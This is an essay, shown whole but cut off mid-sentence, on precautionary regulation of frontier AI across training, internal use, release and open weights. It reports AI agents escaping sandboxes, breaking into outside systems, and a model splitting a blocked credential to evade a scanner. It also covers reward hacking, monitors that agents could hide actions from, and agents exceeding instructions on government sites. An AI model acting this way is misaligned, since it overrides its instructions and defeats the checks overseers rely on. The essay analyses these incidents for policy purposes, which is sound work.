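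Extinction through loss of control depends on more steps. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* sets out the standard theory, which comes mainly from Nick Bostrom. Whatever its goal, a highly capable system will be better able to achieve it by staying switched on, keeping that goal unchanged and acquiring more resources. It may therefore resist people who try to correct it, even without any hostility towards them. Researchers have seen agents get round safeguards, and hints of resistance to correction in staged experiments of the kind that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. Nobody has seen a system keep control of its own operation despite a determined effort to shut it down, and nobody knows how to test whether a system could defeat humanity.

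Whether the evidence of catastrophic AI risk justifies precaution depends on the standard. Many qualified people accept the theory behind the risk, and its early steps have been partly observed, so it arguably meets the Seabed Disputes Chamber's standard of "plausible indications". It probably falls short under *Pfizer*, because the last and most important steps remain conjecture. A government might still fund research into those steps, which the European Commission counts as a precautionary response.

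The difference matters most for the halt, because the ruin argument works only if humanity could not recover from the harm. Even strong evidence of cyberattacks therefore cannot substitute for evidence of extinction risk. The risk of recoverable disasters is enough to justify requiring developers to test their models, guard them against theft and report incidents. A government can impose these duties without taking a side in the debate over extinction.

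## At which stage of development should precaution apply?

A rule that requires developers to test their models, safeguard them and report incidents must specify when those duties begin. Early rules focused on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires safeguards during development only at its Critical level. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had classed none of them as Critical.

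The developer of a frontier model first trains it on a huge body of text and other data. The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. During much of this training the model can use tools, for example to write and run code. Employees then start using the model, followed by chosen customers and the public. Some developers also publish the parameters.

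| Stage | Harm that can occur | Can the developer undo it? | Who outside can see it | What a restriction costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large run | Little yet, but the money spent makes a later stop harder | Yes, by ending the run | Almost nobody | The model's expected benefits, minus the cost of training |
| RL with tools | The model attacks outside systems or learns to cheat; thieves copy it | It can go back to an earlier version, but cannot reverse an intrusion or a theft | Victims, and reviewers the developer invites | Delay, and extra computing for monitoring |
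| Internal deployment | Agents get round their limits, using employees' access | It can withdraw access, but cannot recall leaked information | Invited reviewers | Slower research |
| Limited release | A chosen customer misuses the model | It can cut the customer off, but cannot recall a finished attack tool | Those customers and outside testers | Defenders outside the group wait |
| General release | Misuse on a large scale | It can withdraw the model, with the same limit | Anyone can try the model | Lost revenue, and lost benefits to users |
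| Open weights | Misuse after someone removes the safeguards | No | Anyone can examine the model, but nobody can track all its uses | Users depend on a few suppliers |

### Before a large run begins

A model can be stolen as soon as training produces a usable version, and stolen parameters, like openly released ones, cannot be recalled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model parameters, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

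Stopping also becomes more expensive once training is over. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Suppose a run costs $2 billion and a harmless model would bring benefits of $5 billion. Cancelling the run in advance gives up $3 billion, but scrapping the finished model gives up $5 billion, because the $2 billion has already been spent. In Kaivanto's terms, the false alarm now costs two-thirds more, so a regulator needs stronger evidence to justify stopping. Managers who approved the spending may also be reluctant to admit it was a mistake.

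The case for acting later is that most of what people know about a model comes from training and testing it. The biologists advising the company about to train its largest model disagreed partly because they had no model to examine. Suppose the $2 billion run has a 5% chance of producing a harmful model, which would do $100 billion of damage if nobody stopped it, and a 95% chance of producing a harmless one worth $5 billion. Suppose also that tests after training would reliably identify a harmful model and the company would then scrap it. Training and then testing is worth 0.95 × 5 − 2 = $2.75 billion on average, and cancelling is worth nothing, so the company should train the model and test it.

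That calculation assumes that a harmful model does no damage before the tests are finished. If it had a 60% chance of doing so, the expected loss during training would be 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 billion = $3 billion, and the company should cancel the run, as it should for any chance above 55%. But if isolation and monitoring cost $0.4 billion and cut the chance from 60% to 10%, the run would be worth $1.85 billion. On figures like these, the best precaution before a run is to prepare containment rather than cancel. People who fear human extinction would reject the figures, because they put no finite price on the damage and would not accept a 10% chance that containment fails.

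### Training with tools

The 2026 incidents made the chance of harm during development much harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model with strong hacking skills could cause serious harm. A malicious person could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself, which can happen without any customer using it. After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The models in Anthropic's incidents were also running without their cyber safeguards, which testers had deliberately left off to measure the models' full abilities. At both companies, a model under test had weaker protection than the version customers used.

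Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in the meantime. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after strengthening isolation, expanding monitoring and raising its standards for evidence of aligned behaviour. On 1 September it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

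OpenAI's new monitoring applies strong precaution on a small scale. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is practical because stopping one task for an hour disrupts little. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing that is, so outsiders cannot tell what the precaution costs the company overall.

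About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) therefore presented the pause alongside those incidents, although OpenAI later attributed it to the configuration error. The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

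OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them) and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened the network restrictions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the resulting offline setup. The company reported finding no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. This evidence is useful, but OpenAI both gathered it and judged it sufficient, as it had in August.

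Anthropic's pauses were narrower. After its own incidents, it suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August, with a detector that blocks escape attempts in real time. Outside testers also had to follow a set of required practices, such as checking that a sandbox is sealed before each evaluation. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most had resumed by the same date, while the rest were waiting for either human review or a better detector. Amodei's six-week delay to new models, late in the year, was broader.

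Training also deserves attention because a model can learn bad habits that appear later. One example is "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing the task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed this. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and to satisfy a grader, it would give advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Developers can reverse such mistakes if they notice them early. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks.

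### Safety cases before training continues

During its September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), which proposes a more general rule that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those engineers submit for hazardous plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied safety cases to development as well as deployment, but now a leading developer was proposing to make them a condition of its own training.

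The proposal is close to strong precaution in form, because whoever wants to continue must justify doing so. It is weaker in two respects. It applies to continuing RL, not to starting the first large training run, when there is no model to examine. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that engineers did not design.

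By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as one of the company's new processes. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access. Its internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of its board may oversee them. No regulator takes part. In August, however, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called on California to amend SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law, to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. The amendment would make at least one early-stage precaution a legal requirement.

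### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that its tests had not revealed. In one case, employees had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub.

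OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already copied the method, and several later records on the benchmark credit it. The leak was harmless, and perhaps even useful to the people who copied the method, but it shows why being able to switch off a model does not make internal use reversible. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later. A system that checks one action at a time could approve each step.

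OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it to a limited group, the company built tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones it missed to be minor. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks with no serious evasion of the safeguards.

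Both sides can cite this case. Supporters of acting late can point out that nobody found the failures until employees used the model, so a rule keeping it in the laboratory would have kept them hidden. OpenAI draws that conclusion, arguing that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. Supporters of acting early can reply that the model got past its sandbox before anyone knew it could, and that a more capable model might do more than post an algorithm. A small group of users, close monitoring and a quick way to shut the model down address much of that worry, if the monitoring works.

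Outsiders can do little to check whether it does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe, covers publicly released models but includes internal ones only in some cases, where a model might evade human oversight. The best outside view so far came from a trial between 21 July and 11 August, reported in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and the safety research organisation Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI, under escort and on the company's devices. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

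OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact it, and the reviewers could not disclose what the company removed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs. The trial shows that outside reviewers can find important weaknesses before release, but it gives them no power to stop development or release.

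Restricting internal use mainly hinders the developer's own research. Outsiders can easily overlook this, but it matters a great deal to a company whose models do much of its research. Because models do this research inside the company, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research would take effect at internal deployment, and a company could cross it without releasing anything.

### Limited and general release

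A developer that runs a released model on its own computers can still monitor users, add filters or withdraw the model. OpenAI used all of this flexibility with Astra. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that when the company first slowed its work on the model in August, a White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. After the restricted launch, OpenAI planned to give more defenders access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

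The delay also gave OpenAI time to collect evidence. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs with its safeguards off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model may behave better in a test than outside it. The results should still count in favour of release, and nobody could have obtained them before training.

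Restricting release takes time away from defenders, as in the case of the model that finds software flaws. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. These drawbacks were not always enough to favour a limited release over a long delay. In late September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That was still its latest public position in December.

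A clean test result just before release would have been weaker evidence of safety. After its own incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as those incidents revealed, and it added tests for the behaviour it had missed. Release is therefore a good time to weigh a model's known benefits against its known dangers, but it should not be the only time the model is checked.

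### Open weights

Publishing a model's parameters removes the remaining controls. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against restricting publication, but fairly presents the case for restriction. Users can change an open model, sometimes very easily, so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer sees little of what they do with it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, it may be impossible to withdraw the model. With a closed model, a company can watch for misuse and suspend accounts, and the essay accepts that such measures measurably reduce risk at OpenAI and Anthropic.

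The essay objects that precaution has become a reason to keep the best models closed indefinitely. OpenAI released an open model in August 2025 partly because it was less capable than GPT-5, which came out two days later, and Meta cited safety concerns when it suggested it might stop opening its strongest models. If this continues, everyone else will have to rent AI from a few companies, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". Outsiders could not inspect the models for hidden faults, specialists could not adapt them freely for medicine or local government, and users would have to send the companies their private data. Developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, which suggests how much experimentation a restriction could prevent.

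The essay would therefore permit open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Others besides model developers can also prevent harm, such as suppliers who control the ingredients of weapons and security companies that repair software. Licensing and liability rules also favour closed developers because, unlike open developers, they can show a regulator that they control their models.

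The essay's 2025 claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is now outdated. A year later, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. Publishing Astra's parameters would give its hacking abilities to everyone, without the refusals and monitoring that made OpenAI willing to release it. The essay also asks for confident evidence before any restriction, but much of that evidence about a frontier model might arrive only after release, when it would be too late to act on it.

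Dependence on a few companies is still a strong argument against a permanent ban, but it is weaker against a delay. A developer that first offers a model through its own computers can learn how people misuse the model while it can still be withdrawn, and defenders can repair the flaws the model finds. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting applies well here. The developer should have to decide by a set date whether the evidence justifies keeping the model closed, because without a date the delay becomes the permanent gap that the essay objects to.

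Even this essay would accept, if necessary, a rule requiring frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document how they reached their decision. These requirements fit weak precaution well. Evaluators would need to test an open-weight model after removing its refusals, because somebody will remove them once the model is public.

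## Can precautionary rules fit general-purpose models?

Even if evaluators remove an open model's refusals, they can test it only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Precautionary rules developed around products for which this was less of a problem. A pesticide maker names the crops and the dose when it applies for approval, so toxicologists know to estimate how much will reach farm workers, rivers and food, though their estimates may be wrong.

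Nobody can draw up a complete list of the ways people might use a general-purpose model. Kaivanto points out that a developer must account for careless users, criminals who take over their accounts, and people who deliberately use the product for purposes its developer never intended. Users can also combine a model with other AI tools and run some models on their own computers in any country.

What a general-purpose model can do also changes after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare drugs with banks. A manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think frontier AI is more like banking. The same model often gives better answers with more computing time per question, and dozens of copies working together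 can do things that one copy cannot. A safety assessment made at release may therefore be out of date within months.

A regulator who does not know how people will use a model cannot total either side of Kaivanto's calculation, which weighs the harm a restriction would prevent against the benefits it would forgo.

### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial of a new product under a regulator's supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. The term "sandbox" also refers to the sealed computing environments from which AI agents escaped in 2026. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for financial products, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). By 2024 there were 142 operating worldwide. Trials usually last about six months.

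Kaivanto uses signal detection to explain why supervised trials work. Suppose a bank wants an AI system to screen loan applicants. If the system is harmful, using it everywhere would do damage of 1,000, and if it is harmless, banning it would lose benefits of 1. With a 5% prior probability of harm and a *d′* of 1 (a measure of how well evidence separates harmful systems from harmless ones), the regulator should ban it without waiting for evidence. If the bank first tries the system on 1% of applicants, a harmful one can do damage of only about 10 during the trial. Stopping the trial of a harmless system still loses nearly the whole benefit, because that system would have been approved. The ratio of the two losses falls from 1:1,000 to about 1:10, so the regulator's decision now depends on the evidence. These figures are invented, and they assume that the trial would reveal a harmful system.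 Supervision also raises *d′*, since the regulator sees how the product works, and it gives both sides better estimates of the losses.

Kaivanto concludes that a sandbox suits particular applications of a general-purpose model but not the model itself. His calculation needs a list of possible harms, which a bank and its regulator can write together for a loan system. For the underlying model the list would be endless, so the regulator has no ratio to keep within bounds. In 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox limited to one kind of application, AI medical devices.

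Even a small trial of the model could also cause widespread harm, a problem Kaivanto does not stress. Limiting a loan system to 1% of applicants cuts the damage to about 1% because each wrong decision hurts one person. Limiting a model to 1% of its users does not cut the damage in the same way if a single user could start an epidemic with it. The Hugging Face breach arose in one of OpenAI's own tests, so a limit on outside users would not have prevented it.

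Kaivanto allows that a sandbox for general-purpose models might rest on some other theory. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) offers a candidate, in which the regulator sets a quota on how widely people may use a technology and changes it only as confidence in the technology's safety rises or falls. The regulator must then judge safety but doesn't have to list the technology's uses. OpenAI's gradual release of Astra worked roughly like this, except that the company set its own quota and had commercial reasons to raise it. A quota is also useless once a developer has published a model's parameters, because nobody can then limit how widely people use the model.

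### Where the law draws its lines

Legislators who cannot list the harms still have to decide whom a rule covers. They can define coverage by what people use AI for, by a property of the model, or by the size of the company that built it. The table gives the main numerical thresholds, which all apply to models or companies because use-based rules specify activities.

| Line | Where it comes from | What follows |
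|---|---|---|
| 10²³ training operations, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | European Commission guidelines | The Commission generally treats the model as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright |
| A modification that takes more than a third of the original model's training operations | European Commission guidelines | Whoever modified the model takes on those duties, for the modification only |
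| 10²⁵ training operations | EU AI Act | The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and safety duties apply |
| 10²⁶ training operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million | California's SB 53 | The law's heaviest duties apply to the company |
| $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Whatever duties legislators choose |

### Regulating uses

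Rules about use work best where the harm depends on the setting. An employer can check whether hiring software rejects women more often than men, and a regulator can audit the employer. The EU AI Act takes this approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or credit scoring. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine, which may be risky before anyone knows what it will power.

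Use-based rules miss dangers that arise before a model is used. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the hospital or bank that later buys access to it can do little to detect the fault. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulating the user makes little sense when the danger is that the system will blackmail or defraud that user.

These rules can also be more burdensome than they look. House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs and to services such as insurance. The bill counted intermediate steps as decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might therefore have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected that reading, but companies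 would have had to plan for it.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules have not had a real test, because legislators postponed them just before they were due to apply in August 2026. The amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it delayed the rules for fields such as employment and credit until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices until August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels only gained time. The Act's bans on particular practices do apply, but they cover uses that legislators could name in advance.

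### Regulating models by computation

The EU AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capabilities, which legislators cannot measure directly. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to providers of open models.

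The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the provider. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that one will. The provider may argue that the model lacks such abilities or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. Because training and sales can continue in the meantime, the rule combines something like Wingspread's burden of proof with remedies closer to Rio's.

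The presumption does not apply to a smaller model, even one that is just as capable, so the burden moves to the Commission. It can still classify the model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 51* also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technology makes that necessary, for instance because algorithms improve. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose. That status brings only the lighter duties, and the Commission would have to justify the safety duties separately.

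The need for such powers grows every year. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds annually. A model that took 10²⁵ operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ when enforcement began two years later, far below the threshold. The Commission might not be able to classify that model as a systemic risk, because the definition compares it with the most advanced models of the day and it would only match the best of two years earlier. It would still be as useful to a criminal as the original was, so a relative definition is better suited to studying new dangers than to controlling old ones.

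Computation is also becoming harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a total should include failed training runs or the generation of artificial training data. They also ask what happens if a covered model designs a more efficient successor that stays under the threshold. Their main example of a model that a threshold would miss is OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding, but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's vetoed SB 1047.

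A compute threshold can be too broad as well as too narrow, because ordinary models will cross it as computing gets cheaper. Raising the threshold would spare the developers of those models unnecessary duties, but would leave out more of the efficient models that should be covered.

The one-third rule leaves most people who adapt a model without a provider's duties, which is sensible for a hospital that trains a model on its own records. But removing a model's refusals also takes far less than a third of the original training compute, so the person who does it doesn't take on a provider's duties either. The original developer therefore has to anticipate the change before publishing the parameters.

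The postponement did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

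Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission was evidently still relying on the companies to learn what had happened. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which Stuart Russell and others warn that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to check claims about computing and test results itself.

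In these cases, the Commission already knew which companies to question but had difficulty checking their answers, so the 10²⁵ threshold was probably not the obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the voluntary code of practice that providers can use to show compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Meta had not.

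### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems, and consider everything those companies do. A company-wide rule can address risks that do not come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a security system, or a spy might steal a training method and use it to build a different model. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If a company excluded virology papers from the training data of its most capable agent but kept an older, weaker model trained on them, each might pass its own assessment while the two together could help somebody make a virus.

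The approach also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. A company could report on any dangerous abilities it has found at regular intervals, and separately before a major decision, whether it calls the result a new model or an update.

The obvious way to evade such a rule is to split spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that a sham would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

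They are less confident about dangerous abilities that spread beyond the frontier. If a small company could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, a spending threshold of $1 billion would miss it. Restricting who may possess such models might be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer, apart from spending heavily on stronger defences.

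California and New York have adopted hybrid tests. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. A revenue test exempts universities and small firms, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing, which their spending test would cover.

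The incidents of 2026 support the case for looking at companies as a whole. The hundreds of agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face had weaker safeguards than customers had, and no assessment of a single released model would have described them. But a law that covers the right companies must also impose the right duties. SB 53 already applied to companies of OpenAI's size, but it did not require monitoring during training and evaluation, which OpenAI asked California to mandate in August.

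### When the harm cannot be specified

Strong precaution loses most of its usefulness if developers must prove that every possible use of a model is safe, because that demand, taken literally, amounts to a permanent ban. Strong precaution can still work for one danger at a time, as capability thresholds do, but only for dangers that somebody has already described.

Weak precaution fits general-purpose models better, because the loss from a false alarm depends on the measure. A halt gives up the model's benefits, so nobody can calculate the loss without knowing what people would have done with the model. Protecting the parameters against theft costs roughly the same whether people use the model to write software or to design medicines, so a regulator can know that cost without knowing the model's benefits. The harm that protection prevents remains uncertain, but the known dangers set a minimum,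 and any unforeseen dangers would add to it, since a thief could cause those as well. If the known dangers alone justify the measure, the regulator does not need a complete list of dangers.

The same reasoning supports incident reporting, monitoring for unauthorised actions, and, for the first months after release, keeping a model where its developer can withdraw it. Monitoring can expose users' private data, and delaying the publication of parameters holds up outside researchers, though officials can estimate most of these harms in advance. Topic filters are a harder case because their designers have to identify a danger first, and the filters may block useful work on the same subject.

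The duty to investigate risks is the other part of precaution that still fits general-purpose models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier regulation should, at least for now, mainly help the public and officials understand the risks. They warn against making a law apply only once a developer finds a dangerous property in its model, since the developer would then have a reason not to look. A rule based on the company's size removes that reason, because the company has to investigate and report whatever it finds.

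This is close to the duty of due diligence that the seabed judges described. It does not require anyone to predict the harm, but someone outside the company must be able to test what the company reports. The Commission has the legal power to evaluate a model itself when a provider's answers are insufficient, but in November 2026 it was still asking for information.

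## Would slowing frontier AI increase risk?

Unlike reporting and inspection rules, a slowdown would limit how fast companies can develop models. Critics say it could make AI more dangerous. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk* sets out a method for examining such claims, called risk-risk analysis. It compares the danger that regulators want to reduce (the target risk) with any danger that the measure creates or increases (the countervailing risk), and considers who bears each.

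Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, for example, warmed the climate. Governments did not bring CFCs back, because that would have been worse for both the ozone layer and the climate. In 2016 they agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to also phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the main group of warming substitutes. Finding a countervailing risk is therefore a reason to estimate its size and look for a second measure to reduce it before giving up on the first.

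Critics of an AI slowdown point to five countervailing risks. How serious each one is depends on who slows down.

| Countervailing risk | One company slows | One country slows | Countries slow together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful developers take the lead | High, because rivals are close behind | Moderate, and higher in a long halt | Low, apart from secret projects and states that stay out |
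| Computing power accumulates, and progress later comes in a jump | Low, because rivals keep advancing | Moderate | High, unless the agreement also limits chips |
| Defensive tools arrive late | Low, if rivals offer similar tools | Moderate | High, but attackers' tools are late too |
| Power concentrates in whoever is exempt | The company keeps its best models to itself | The state and a few approved companies gain | Whoever runs the permitted project gains |
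| Diseases and other dangers last longer | Low | Moderate | High |

### Who takes the lead

The most common objection is that if a careful developer slows down, its customers, staff and investors may move to a less careful one, which then builds the most capable models. A single company has little room to slow down without being overtaken. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually a few months or less apart, and that they usually lead Chinese developers by no more than six to 12 months.

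Even if every American company slowed down, China might not overtake the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the gap would be much larger if Chinese companies did not benefit from following the leaders. They train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), buy training data months later at a lower price, and pick up ideas that others have published or stolen. The newsletter cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead by half. On that estimate, slower progress in America would also slow progress in China, because there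 would be less to copy.

How much of its lead over China the United States would keep depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, would erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead at all. If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from each new model.

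In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the distribution of chips. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. If the two companies were equally able, this advantage might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast. It could then match its competitor's pace with some of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack adds that moving fast also causes setbacks, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

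Both analyses are about pacing, or slowing development, and say less about a complete halt. If American companies stopped for a year or more, Chinese developers could keep learning from the models already on sale until they caught up. Both analyses also depend on how well companies protect their models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Parrack thinks that if China can steal a model's parameters, the American lead is "functionally illusory" whatever the pace. He counts this in favour of pacing, because it would give companies time to protect their models. Security work is therefore close to what Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior option, one that reduces both risks.

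If a slowdown shifts the lead to another developer or country, it raises risk only if the new leader is more dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. The safety record is also inconclusive. The most serious incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, but other developers may have had incidents they didn't disclose.

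An international slowdown avoids most of this problem if the parties keep to it. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues makes verification central because the governments involved do not trust one another. The remaining danger would come from secret projects and countries that never joined.

### How likely displacement has to be

Suppose that a developer's next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a pause to improve its safeguards would cut this to 3%. With probability *q*, the pause lets a less careful rival take the lead with a model that has a 12% chance of causing one. The figures are invented. The total risk with the pause is

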